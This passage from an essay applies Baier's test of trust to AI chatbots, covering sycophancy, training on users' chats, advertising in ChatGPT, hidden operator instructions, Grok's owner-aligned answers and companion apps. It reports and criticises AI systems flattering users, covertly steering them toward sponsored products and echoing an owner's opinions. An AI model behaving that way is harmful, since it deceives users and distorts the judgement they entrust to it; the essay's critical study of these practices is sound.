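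People enjoyed empty praise long before chatbots. In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. Praise made people feel better and think better of the computer, even when they knew it had nothing to do with how well they had done. Chan and Sengupta (2010) reported that insincere flattery also works between people, even when its target sees through it. The 1997 study was small, but its computers were far less charming than GPT-4o, and its result fits the newer and much larger experiments.

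This evidence still falls short of Baier's test in one way. People learned from the labels that the chatbot might flatter them, but not that a company was counting on their enjoying it, which is the fact that Baier thought would offend a person of normal pride. People put up with defects, such as an assistant that "may agree with you even when you are wrong". A message like "We found that you come back more often when it agrees with you, so we left it that way" would tell them how somebody is treating them. It might well make more people angry, and more of them might leave. Researchers could easily add such a message to an experiment like this one, provided that it was true or that they explained the deception afterwards.

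### A pass or a false pass?

Users might enjoy flattery just as much even after the second message. If the pleasure lasts and most of them stay, the relationship passes Baier's test, as it can when a company openly relies on people's response to warm language.

Trust should sometimes survive the user learning what the company relies on. A man who tells his assistant about his first loaf of bread may want only congratulations. He may not mind learning that the company relies on his enjoying them, much as a customer may not mind a barber who admires every haircut, because he has not entrusted the company with anything that the flattery damages.

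Advice is different. The woman who has fallen out with her sister wants to know whether to apologise, and she treats the assistant's answer as evidence. If its agreement makes her surer that she was right, it has affected her judgement about her sister, which is what she entrusted to it. A warning gives her a reason to discount the answer, but the experiments suggest that she will not discount it by much. Baier's test depends on people being able to use what they learn, and she largely cannot, so trust in the assistant's advice passes the test when it should not.

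The other half of the relied-on quality, the user's failure to notice the source of her pleasure, also survives a general warning better than one might expect. A user can know that an assistant sometimes flatters people without noticing that it is flattering her now. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that people readily accept that others are open to a bias while doubting that they are themselves. Similarly, in the case of the intelligence officer, citizens knew that there were secrets but not that he was hiding an abuse among them. If the test requires a user to know that this particular answer agrees with her because agreement pleases her, few arrangements of this kind would pass, because the answer would lose most of its value as evidence and she would have little reason to ask.

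Adults are entitled to prefer comfort to advice, but the blind trial doesn't show that most people do, even though most chose the flattering chatbot. They didn't know which one flattered, and they chose it because it understood them, not because they had decided to do without an honest opinion. To find out whether people accept the reliance, one would have to tell them about it and ask at a calm moment, before they have a quarrel to discuss. Someone who then says, "When I'm upset, just be on my side", has accepted it. Her consent would not cover her sister, who is not a party to the arrangement and may wait a long time for an apology. Baier admitted that her test leaves out such people.

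A better standard for advice is whether the user would still want the assistant to behave this way if she could see how it was affecting her judgement. Few people would, if truthfulness is what they most want from AI. An assistant can meet this standard without being cold. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it could offer several points of view, or ask questions that help people reason through a quarrel, before it takes a side. For example, it could ask the woman what her sister would say happened, which would be kind without telling her what she wanted to hear.

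### What ChatGPT's growth can tell us

One could argue that the public has already taken the test, since use of ChatGPT kept growing after users learned that OpenAI had trained it in a way that made it flatter them. When OpenAI published its explanation, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By late 2025 the figure was 700 million, according to Mother Jones, and it has since passed a billion.

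This does not show that users kept their trust once they knew, because most may never have known. OpenAI explained itself in two posts on its own website. Someone who started using ChatGPT in 2026 to write job applications has probably read neither, but she counts towards the total the same as someone who read both and kept his account. The total can also rise while people leave. If 50 million people had left in disgust and 250 million others had joined, it would still have risen from 500 to 700 million.

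Users who did read the posts learned that OpenAI had made a mistake and undone it, but not that the company was relying on their pleasure in agreement and meant to continue. Their staying therefore shows at most that they forgave the mistake. They also went back to a version of GPT-4o with what OpenAI called "more balanced" behaviour. Some users later grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o altogether, which is evidence of attachment to it but not of trust in its advice.

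A weekly count of users also includes people who no longer ask ChatGPT about their marriages but still use it to convert recipes from cups to grams. OpenAI could learn more from its own records, for example by comparing how often people asked for personal advice before and after they read about the update. It would have to account for the rise in requests to chatbots for personal advice that was happening regardless of the update.

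## What companies do with users' conversations

Users help to train an assistant by talking to it as well as by pressing the thumbs-down button. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companies have already collected most of the English text they can find on the web, which gives them a reason to use what their own customers type. Users who confide in an assistant may therefore be giving its maker training data it needs, and whether they know this matters to Baier's test.

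### What the policies allow

King and her colleagues at Stanford read 28 policies and help pages from six American companies, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Companies revise these documents often, so the table uses newer pages where possible: OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (both updated in March 2026), OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The rows for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon come from King and colleagues and describe the companies' policies in 2025.

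| Company and assistant | Does it train on consumers' chats? | How a user can stop it | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes, by default | Change a setting, or use Temporary Chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Google, Gemini | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | Turn the setting off, or use temporary chats | 18 months unless the user changes this; 72 hours with the setting off |
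| Anthropic, Claude | Yes, if the user allows it in a setting that was preset to "on" in 2025 | Change the setting | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days if not |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes, by default | Change a setting | For a limited time, with exceptions |
| Meta, Meta AI | Yes, by default | No clear way | As long as Meta considers it necessary |
| Amazon, Nova | Apparently, going by a notice in the product | Not stated | Some chats indefinitely |

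These defaults apply to consumers. OpenAI does not train on what its business customers type unless they agree, and Anthropic's 2025 terms did not apply to its commercial plans.

Microsoft told users that it removes names, phone numbers and addresses before training and does not train on chats with users it knows to be under 18. OpenAI promises only to take steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Meta also trains on people's posts and photos, though not their private messages, and planned to use conversations with its assistant to target advertising.

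People read some of the chats. At Google, reviewers, including contractors, judge whether Gemini's answers were poor or harmful and suggest better ones. Google first detaches these chats from the user's account, so deleting a chat does not delete a copy that a reviewer has seen, which Google keeps for up to three years. Turning off Keep Activity stops reviewers from using future chats to improve Google's products, but staff may still read them for safety reasons. If a user who has turned it off sends feedback on an answer, the feedback includes up to 24 hours of their chats.

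Google warns users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The warning is honest but hard to follow for someone asking Gemini about a lump in her neck. Removing her name from the conversation doesn't remove what she wrote about herself. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* report in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person.

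Anthropic changed its policy most sharply. Until September 2025 it trained only on the chats of consumers who had "explicitly opted in". On 28 August 2025 it announced that users would have to decide whether to allow training, and that it would keep their chats for five years if they agreed, about sixty times as long as if they refused. Existing users had to choose by 28 September to keep using Claude. Anthropic later moved that deadline to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "on". Users can change the setting later, but they cannot withdraw chats that Anthropic has already trained on.

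### When a court asks for the chats

A company may also have to hand over chats that it would rather keep. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in July 2025 they asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs as evidence. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. These were a random sample of conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample, but a federal judge in New York upheld an order to produce it on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's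 Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

An earlier order in the same case, which in 2025 required OpenAI to keep chats that people had deleted, had upset users more. "You're telling me my deleted chatgpt chats are actually not deleted", one user wrote on X, in a post that drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. OpenAI later got the order lifted. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* presents the company as the defender of its users' privacy, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to resist the order, since the plaintiffs wanted the chats as evidence against it.

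Some people no doubt trusted OpenAI less after learning about the order, but the relationship does not fail Baier's test for that reason. OpenAI had not been relying on users' ignorance that a court might overrule its deletion policy, and it opposed the order in public. The case shows more about the risk of storing chats. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, and a court cannot order a company to produce chats that it no longer has. A company that keeps chats for years therefore risks having to disclose them in lawsuits that have nothing to do with the users who wrote them, and few users are likely to think of this when they ask for advice about a divorce.

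### What users know

Many regular users do not know that companies train on their chats. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 54% did not know that companies could use their chats to improve models, 36% did know and about 10% did not believe it. Asked whether they could opt out, 76% were not sure and 14% knew that they could. Since 93% of respondents used ChatGPT, which trains on chats by default, the practice probably applied to most of those who were unaware of it.

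The survey took place in June and July 2024, and some people may have learned more since then from news of the court orders. It also covered only training, and people who have never heard that companies train on chats are unlikely to know that reviewers' copies can be kept for three years.

Other users suspect that something happens to their chats but aren't sure what. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated the statement that their chats would stay private at 40 on average, on a scale where 50 was neutral. They also rated 30 scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations went to an outside body, such as a hospital, an insurer or a technology company, and on average found this inappropriate regardless of the recipient or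 purpose.

They found it about four points worse, on a 100-point scale, if nobody had informed them. Asking for their consent made no detectable difference compared with only informing them. This suggests that people particularly dislike not being told. They may still care about consent, since the scenarios were hypothetical and even those in which the user had been asked averaged well below neutral.

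Companies have, in a sense, told users what they do with their conversations. But King and colleagues had to read six documents to establish what OpenAI does with chats. They also found that companies generally email customers about major changes to their main privacy policy, but not about changes to the secondary pages, which contain much of the detail about AI. A user who has never read these pages has not been careless, because she would first have needed to know that they existed.

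### Willingness, inertia and ignorance

A company can ask a user for her conversation, take it unless she objects, or use it under a policy so vague that she cannot tell whether the company has used it. Baier's test distinguishes these arrangements by what the company relies on in the user.

Suppose an assistant asks a woman whether the company may train on her chats. The screen has equally prominent buttons for yes and no, and explains that strangers may read some of what she writes. She agrees because the assistant helped her with the forms for her father's care and she would like it to help other people. The company is relying on her willingness to contribute, and she already knows this, so telling her would not make her less willing. Under these conditions, opt-in training passes Baier's test. Google takes a similar approach to Gemini voice recordings, which by default it does not use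 to improve its services.

Her willingness could still fade if she learned something the screen had left out, for example that the company would keep her chats for five years. Baier thought that generosity only sometimes survives exposure. The request itself may also put pressure on people. OpenAI labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", and King and colleagues think this wording is meant to make users feel guilty. A charity's appeal may do the same, and nobody minds much, but a charity is asking people to give. OpenAI's setting is already on, so the label can only discourage users from turning it off.

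Companies that train on users' conversations by default rely on inertia, because most people never change a setting. Relying on inertia can be decent. An employer may enrol new staff in a pension scheme and let them opt out, counting on most of them not to. An employee who learns this may be grateful, because she would have wanted a pension anyway.

It is less clear that users would choose to have companies train on their chats. They may get a better model later, but the company gets most of the benefit. Providers that train on consumers' chats by default don't do so for businesses, whose lawyers read the terms. This may be because providers expect informed customers to refuse or, more innocently, because businesses owe confidentiality to their own clients and pay for it. But the woman with the care forms has described her father's dementia, and she might well have felt that she owed him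 confidentiality too if anyone had asked.

Users' inertia would weaken less than one might hope if they knew that a company relied on it. A user may read that the company trains on conversations by default, decide to change the setting that evening and forget. Knowing about the default overcomes the inertia of users who remember to change it, but not of those who forget, though they would still say that they object. Training by default therefore partly fails the version of Baier's test that asks whether knowledge weakens the quality being relied on. How badly it fails depends on how many users would have agreed if asked.

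A company can test whether users let it train on their conversations by choice or because of the default setting. In an invented example, it shows 1,000 new users a training switch that is already on, and 850 leave it on. It shows another 1,000 the same switch set to off, and 300 turn it on. About 300 in every 1,000 users actively want to contribute, so about 550 of the 850 contribute because of the default. Some of those 550 may not care either way, which is different from objecting, but the company cannot say that all 850 chose to help.

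Anthropic's pop-up is a borderline case. The company called the change a choice, while a law firm's note, Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), described it as training by default. Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic required every user to decide, so it was not relying on users being unaware of the change. But the switch was already on, with a larger button beside it, so the company was likely to gain from people who wanted to get back to their work. Leaving the switch unset would have removed that doubt.

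A company with a vaguely worded policy relies on users' ignorance if it is counting on them not to work out what the wording covers. In King's study, Amazon did not mention AI training in its privacy policy, but a notice in its chatbot told users that it might review and keep conversations to improve its services, "including AI models". Meta's retention policy allowed it to keep information for as long as it needed to "protect our or other's interests". King and colleagues assume that a company which writes that it "may" train on chats is doing so unless it explicitly rules this out. That is a sensible assumption for a cautious user, but it does not prove that the company trains on chats.

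It would be too strict to fail a company for everything its users don't know, because ignorance of any fact ends when someone learns it. Baier allowed that citizens can trust intelligence officers who keep secrets from them. A chatbot user can likewise accept not knowing how engineers filter her conversations, but she has much more reason to object to not knowing whether the company uses them at all. Vague wording can also have innocent reasons, since lawyers like to leave room for future products. One can tell the difference by asking whether the company could replace "we may" with "we do" and keep its users' trust.

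In August 2025, researchers found that Google search was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared without realising that strangers could find them. Tran and colleagues report that these conversations exposed passport numbers and medical records. After a public outcry, OpenAI removed the feature that made them searchable. The company may never have intended to exploit users' confusion, but the feature could not continue once people understood it.

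### Knowing and carrying on

Some users know roughly what happens to their chats, dislike it and keep using the assistant. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this digital resignation. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), which predates ChatGPT, they describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel they can't, and argue that companies encourage this feeling.

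Most people in Tran's survey doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 27% had used it for mental health support. The survey didn't cover why they used it this way. Some may be resigned, some may think the help is worth the loss of privacy, and some may only have asked which exercises are good for a sore knee. On average, respondents were also willing to let a chatbot use their past chats to personalise its answers, so they do not object to every use.

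Baier's test is hard to apply to a resigned user. She already knows that the company trains on her chats and she has not left, so the relationship appears to survive the knowledge. But the company now relies on her belief that nothing can be done rather than on her ignorance, so one also has to ask whether that belief would survive her learning that the company relies on it.

Part of her resignation probably would not survive Baier's test. If she wants the company to stop training on her chats, she can usually change a setting in about a minute, but three-quarters of the British users were not sure they could. Telling her where the setting is would end that part of her resignation. A company that benefits from the resignation therefore has a reason to leave the setting hard to find.

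In other respects she is right. All six companies in King's study appeared to train on users' chats by default, so switching between them would not avoid the practice. No setting stops a court from asking for her chats, or Google's staff from reading them for safety reasons. She could use an assistant that keeps no logs, such as the Swiss company Proton's, or run a model on her own computer. Either may be less capable than the assistant she is used to, and running a model herself takes some technical skill.

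A user might be angry to learn that a company counts on her being resigned to how it uses her conversations. But like Baier's frightened wife without an income, she may stay anyway, so her continued use mostly shows that she has few alternatives.

Some people keep using chatbots but withhold sensitive information. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 37% of those who used a chatbot in their leisure time said they never entered sensitive information, and another 13% said they always edited it out. These figures may be too high, since people do not always recognise what is sensitive. Grosse and Ebert mention that someone who asks a chatbot what to do about her depression might not think she is disclosing anything. But at least some of these users have probably decided not to trust the assistant with their secrets.

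It would be more informative to see what people do when they can refuse without losing anything. Anthropic's pop-up came close to this, since a user could refuse to let the company train on her chats and keep using Claude as before. Anthropic knows how many users refused. That number would understate how many objected, because the training switch was already on, but it would still be better evidence of users' willingness than the number who stayed.

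## Advertisers, business customers and owners

A company that trains on its users' conversations at least wants the assistant to improve, but others with an interest in the answers may want something else. An advertiser wants to sell the user a mattress, a shop with an assistant on its website wants to avoid paying refunds, and the owner of an AI company may want the public to share his politics. These interests are not wrong in themselves, since Baier's shopkeeper had his own too. They become a problem under Baier's test when one of these parties relies on something in the user that would disappear if she learned they were relying on it.

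### Where the advertising is

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. By 21 October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate that about 60,000 were advertising in early October. The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026).

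Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus also carry ads, according to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. The Center for Humane Technology's *Advertising Is Coming to AI* reports that Elon Musk has said Grok, the chatbot on X, will show ads in its responses. Musk also said that the ideal time to advertise a product is when the user is asking about the problem it solves. Meta planned to use conversations with its assistant to target ads. OpenAI's biggest competitors, by contrast, presented themselves as ad-free and ran Super Bowl commercials that portrayed ads as a threat to chatbots' integrity, according to *Advertising in AI Chatbots* by Snyder, a lawyer for an advertising industry body.

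OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". The company now promises users that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It also says it keeps ads separate from answers and clearly labeled, keeps conversations private from advertisers, and never sells users' data to advertisers.

What a ChatGPT user types affects which ads he sees. If he asks which running shoes suit flat feet, he may see an ad for running shoes below the answer. If he has personalisation on, OpenAI may also use his past chats and what ChatGPT remembers about him. OpenAI explains on a help page that ads still follow the current chat when personalisation is off. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a choice that some users get before ads are personalised.

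### What OpenAI tells advertisers

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced in August that ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Under the heading "Where decisions take shape", it describes people who come to ChatGPT to choose software, plan a renovation or look for a job. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can write "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products might be relevant.

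OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) tells users that their chats stay private and that advertisers receive only total views and clicks. It also says that what users are discussing shapes the ads they see. This is consistent with the account given to advertisers, and both are public. But the users' account is mostly about what sellers will not learn, whereas the advertisers' account is about how useful a user's indecision is to them.

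A user who reads the sales page learns that OpenAI counts on her being undecided when she asks about renovating her kitchen. Knowing this does not make her any less undecided, and she may not mind, since shop windows work the same way. So the arrangement OpenAI describes can pass Baier's test, as long as the promise about the answers is true and the user can tell which part is the ad.

The first condition has become harder to meet. AdExchanger reports that within a few months the ads went from a shaded box with a hard-to-miss "sponsored" label at the top to no box and an indistinct label at the side. OpenAI told AdExchanger that nobody should be left guessing what is an ad, and that users can still tell the ads from the answers. The designers may just have wanted a tidier page, but the company may also be gaining from people who don't notice the label.

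OpenAI could find out by showing both designs. If 30 out of every 1,000 people clicked on the faintly labelled ad and 20 on the boxed one, up to a third of the clicks on the faint version might come from people who had not realised it was an ad. Some people may skip the boxed ad only because they find boxes ugly, so OpenAI would also have to ask those who clicked whether they had known it was an ad. If many had not, and the company kept the faint label, it would be relying on their inattention.

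Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its maker had trained it to earn advertising revenue. The essay on Schneier on Security mentions widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that they have already seen paid placements in its answers. They may well be wrong. If OpenAI is keeping its promise, the speculation harms an honest company, and letting someone independent check would help it.

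In March 2026, about six weeks after it began testing ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI said on its page about the ads that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. This is some evidence that people tolerate labelled ads, but OpenAI was measuring its own product, and users who had not noticed the ads could hardly trust ChatGPT less because of them.

OpenAI may be preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Geo News. Companies that do this in the United States must tell investors in writing what could harm their business. This disclosure would be useful for applying Baier's test. If OpenAI warned that its revenue would fall once users learned some particular fact, it would be stating that it relies on their not knowing it.

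### Experiments with sponsored answers

Researchers have studied the effect of putting advertising into a chatbot's answers, a practice OpenAI says it avoids. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and had 179 Americans use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For one group the chatbot worked normally. For another it mentioned a product in any answer where one fitted, choosing products to match the person's interests. A third group got the same ads with a small "Sponsored" link beneath the answer. The researchers told participants the study was about chatbots' personalities.

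Most people who got ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but many didn't think of them as advertising. One said "it was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only three or four clicked on it. People rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one with no ads. Those who had the label found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. When the researchers brought up advertising, participants tended to call the practice manipulative.

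This is close to what Baier would expect of a rotten relationship, in which trust is high while people don't know what is going on and falls when they do. But each group had only about 60 people, and the chatbot put a product into every remotely relevant answer, which a company that wanted to keep its users probably would not do.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger test with 2,012 people who regularly read ebooks. Each person chose a book from a large catalogue, and the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored one, close to the 20% expected by chance. Listing the sponsored books first in a chatbot's recommendations made little difference. When the researchers told the chatbot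 to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias, although most of those who did could name a book it had promoted. Another group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. Even so, 55.5% of this group chose a sponsored book, and the difference from the unwarned group could be due to chance.

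The researchers then offered everyone a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group. People could choose again after learning which books the study had promoted. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book then fell by about five points. If about 35% had kept it at first, roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

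Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by choices that the chatbot had persuaded them to make. This is true of the books, but Baier's test is about trust in the adviser. A woman can keep a novel because it looks good and still decide never to ask that chatbot for a recommendation again. To test whether people still trusted the chatbot, the researchers would have had to tell them what it had done and then let them choose a second book with it. The stakes were also low, since the sponsored books were selected at random and so were probably no worse than the others. Someone who learned that a chatbot had steered her towards a more expensive mortgage would probably react more strongly.

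The warned group is better evidence because they were told about the promotion before they chose. The warning hardly reduced their readiness to follow the chatbot, much as a banner warning people about flattery hardly reduced their enjoyment of it. But the group may not have taken in the warning, because when the researchers later named the promoted books, they gave up their books about as often as people who had not been warned.

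Telling users that a chatbot's purpose is to persuade may work better than telling them it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared these two notices, each shown on a card before the conversation and in a banner throughout it. The notice about the chatbot's purpose made it less persuasive. The AI notice made no difference, probably because people already knew. Nearly everyone, including those who saw no notice, could say afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no notice wrongly remembered seeing one.

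This supports Baier's view that gullibility weakens when people know that someone is counting on it. It also suggests why earlier warnings did so little. "Some products are sponsored" told users about the products, but not that someone was using the chatbot to persuade them. Gulati and Oliver recommend that companies disclose such commercial intentions. However, the study used a strongly persuasive chatbot, so its findings may not apply to subtler ones. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also warns that people may get used to the notice, and that it helps only if the company describes its purpose honestly.

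### Instructions the customer doesn't see

An operator controls its assistant mainly through standing instructions, often called a system prompt. The software puts these before the customer's first message, so they shape the replies without her seeing them.

Suppose a supermarket tells its assistant to answer only questions about cooking. A customer asks it about her tax return, and it says it can only help with food. She has never seen the instruction, but she wouldn't mind if the supermarket showed it to her. Suppose instead that an airline tells its assistant to offer vouchers to passengers whose flights it has cancelled, and to mention refunds only if they ask. The airline makes money from passengers who don't know they could have a refund, so the instruction would stop working on any passenger who read it.

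Both instructions are hidden, but Baier's exception for intelligence officers distinguishes them. Citizens accept not knowing state secrets because secrecy is part of the work they trust the officers to do. A bank may similarly tell its assistant not to explain which payments set off a fraud check. The bank is relying mostly on criminals' ignorance, and an honest customer who found out about the instruction would be glad of it. The airline's passenger has no such reason to accept being kept ignorant, because she trusted the assistant to help her with a cancelled flight and the instruction makes its help worse.

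The table applies the test to five invented instructions.

| Instruction | What the operator relies on in the customer | If the customer read it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only questions about cooking | Nothing much | She would shrug |
| Recommend only this bank's accounts | Her knowing that banks sell their own products | Nothing changes, unless the assistant claims to give independent advice |
| Don't explain what sets off a fraud check | Ignorance, mostly that of criminals | An honest customer would approve |
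| Mention refunds only if the customer asks | Ignorance of her right to a refund | She would ask for a refund |
| Promote these products without letting the customer notice | Ignorance that the assistant is selling | She would discount the advice |

The airline could add a notice truthfully saying that its assistant follows the company's instructions. But a passenger who knows that there are instructions has not accepted this particular one, just as citizens who accept state secrecy have not accepted an officer's abuse of it.

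The last instruction in the table resembles one that Salvi and colleagues tested. For one group, they told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books subtly and conceal that it was doing so. Only 14.6% of that group reported any bias, and 40.7% chose a sponsored book. The chatbot was less persuasive than when it promoted the books openly, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as they did with the search page. The results did not differ reliably among the five models tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A customer therefore can't count on the provider's training to protect her from such instructions by an operator.

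An operator that writes such an instruction also makes Baier's test easy to apply, because it has put in writing that the customer must not notice. Carter, by contrast, had to infer what Facebook relied on from its behaviour after a scandal.

Customers can sometimes defeat the steering without knowing about it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models whose operators' instructions favoured sponsored products, and found that asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), was enough to undo the effect. A table presumably makes the model set out the alternatives side by side, where the sponsored product's price is easy to see. This doesn't improve the operator's position, because the operator is still relying on customers who don't ask for a table not knowing about the steering.

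### Owners with opinions

Newspapers have always had owners with opinions, but readers who know who owns a paper can allow for the owner's views and compare the paper with a rival. This is harder with an AI assistant, because each user sees only her own conversations, and an answer about immigration looks much the same whether or not someone has slanted it.

The best-known case is Grok, which Musk's company xAI makes. In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, people who asked it about contested subjects such as the war in Gaza could see from the searches it displayed that it was looking up Musk's own posts on X before answering. xAI said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with the company. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to prevent this, and it published them.

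If the explanation is right, nobody at xAI had told Grok to repeat its owner's views. The company would not have been relying on anything, though it may have benefited from behaviour it had not noticed. Once it knew, leaving the behaviour in place would have meant relying on users' belief that Grok was answering independently.

Users would probably have reacted differently from one another to the discovery that Grok consults Musk. Someone who admires Musk might be pleased and continue to trust Grok. Someone who had thought Grok neutral would discount what it says about politics, though he might still use it to fix his spreadsheet. The relationship fails Baier's test for users who believed Grok was neutral and wanted political advice, because learning the truth weakens their trust.

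xAI's decision to publish the instructions was a good response, because it lets outsiders check for the crudest kind of interference. It doesn't let them check the training. An owner who wants an assistant to share his views can choose the examples it learns from and the people who rate its answers, and none of this would show in the instructions. Nor does the influence have to concern politics. A company's assistant will have to answer questions about whether governments should regulate AI companies more strictly, and about which company's assistant is best.

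### Friends, services and double agents

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks people make a basic mistake when they trust companies as they would trust friends. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is trust in a friend's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably because laws, inspections and technology make them. A friend and the post office will both probably deliver a parcel across town, but only the friend does it out of friendship.

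Schneier argues that companies profit when customers mistake a service for a friend, and that AI will make this mistake more common because it talks like a person, which he considers a design choice. He expects AI assistants to become double agents, as he thinks many internet services already are. He wants laws that turn them into ordinary agents, including a duty to act in the user's interest like the one doctors and lawyers have. He also wants governments or non-profit groups to build public models.

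Schneier thinks a company cannot earn interpersonal trust, which is close to trust in Baier's sense. But his image of the double agent fits her test well. Many people serve two parties openly. A house buyer, for example, can find an estate agent useful while knowing that he works for the seller. A double agent depends on one client not knowing about the other, so the arrangement ends when that client finds out. On this view, an assistant may serve an advertiser as well as a user, provided that the user knows when it is doing so.

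CIPPIC takes a harder line. It calls the advertiser a "second customer", the one with the real money, and argues that a company with such a customer starts adapting its users to its advertisers instead of adapting the tool to its users. This is a prediction about incentives, and OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and businesses. But the estate agent comparison is weaker here, because advertisers can influence people even when their role is openly declared. The house buyer can use what she knows about the agent, whereas more than half of the warned participants in the ebook experiment still chose a sponsored book.

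Jacob Erickson's "fake friend dilemma" describes the same worry from the user's side. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (2026) defines it as a situation in which people trust an AI agent that seems supportive but pursues goals that conflict with theirs, and lists covert advertising, political propaganda, nudging and surveillance among the harms. Erickson introduced the idea in *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025), which discusses ads in chatbots that people consult about sensitive matters. That paper argues from imagined examples of what could go wrong, so it is not evidence of what any company has done.

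Baier's test identifies a fake friend whose other goals are secret, but it is less reliable when the terms of service disclose those goals. A lonely man may know that the company behind his assistant sells advertising and still feel that the assistant is on his side when it asks how his day went. If he then buys the supplement it recommends, knowing about the advertising has done little to protect him.

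One reply is that none of this has to happen if users pay. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, companies that want people to keep paying for assistants will have to earn their trust by making real commitments on transparency, privacy, reliability and security, and keeping them in ways that others can verify. A subscriber whose provider does this knows how the company makes its money, and she is paying for what she wants from it. The company relies on her finding the assistant worth the price, and telling her so would not weaken her trust, so such a service can pass the test.

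Payment is neither enough nor strictly necessary for an assistant to pass Baier's test. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Go plan pay and still see ads. A company funded by subscriptions can still rely on customers who forget to cancel, or who renew because the assistant flatters them, and a paid plan does not prevent the owner's opinions from influencing the answers. A free assistant could pass as well as a paid one if users recognise its ads and an outsider has checked its answers.

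The reply also works best for people who can afford a plan without advertisements. ChatGPT shows advertisements to people who cannot pay for Plus, and many of them have no better assistant to switch to.

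## Companion apps and users' attachment

Replika is an American companion app whose maker, Luka, advertises it as "The AI companion who cares". Anyone can chat with it for free. A subscription buys a closer relationship with the companion, whereas a ChatGPT subscription buys a more capable assistant. Replika subscribers can choose whether the companion is their friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and can hold voice calls with it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) gives the price as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Further purchases change the companion's looks, personality and knowledge. About half of Replika's users are in a romantic relationship with it.

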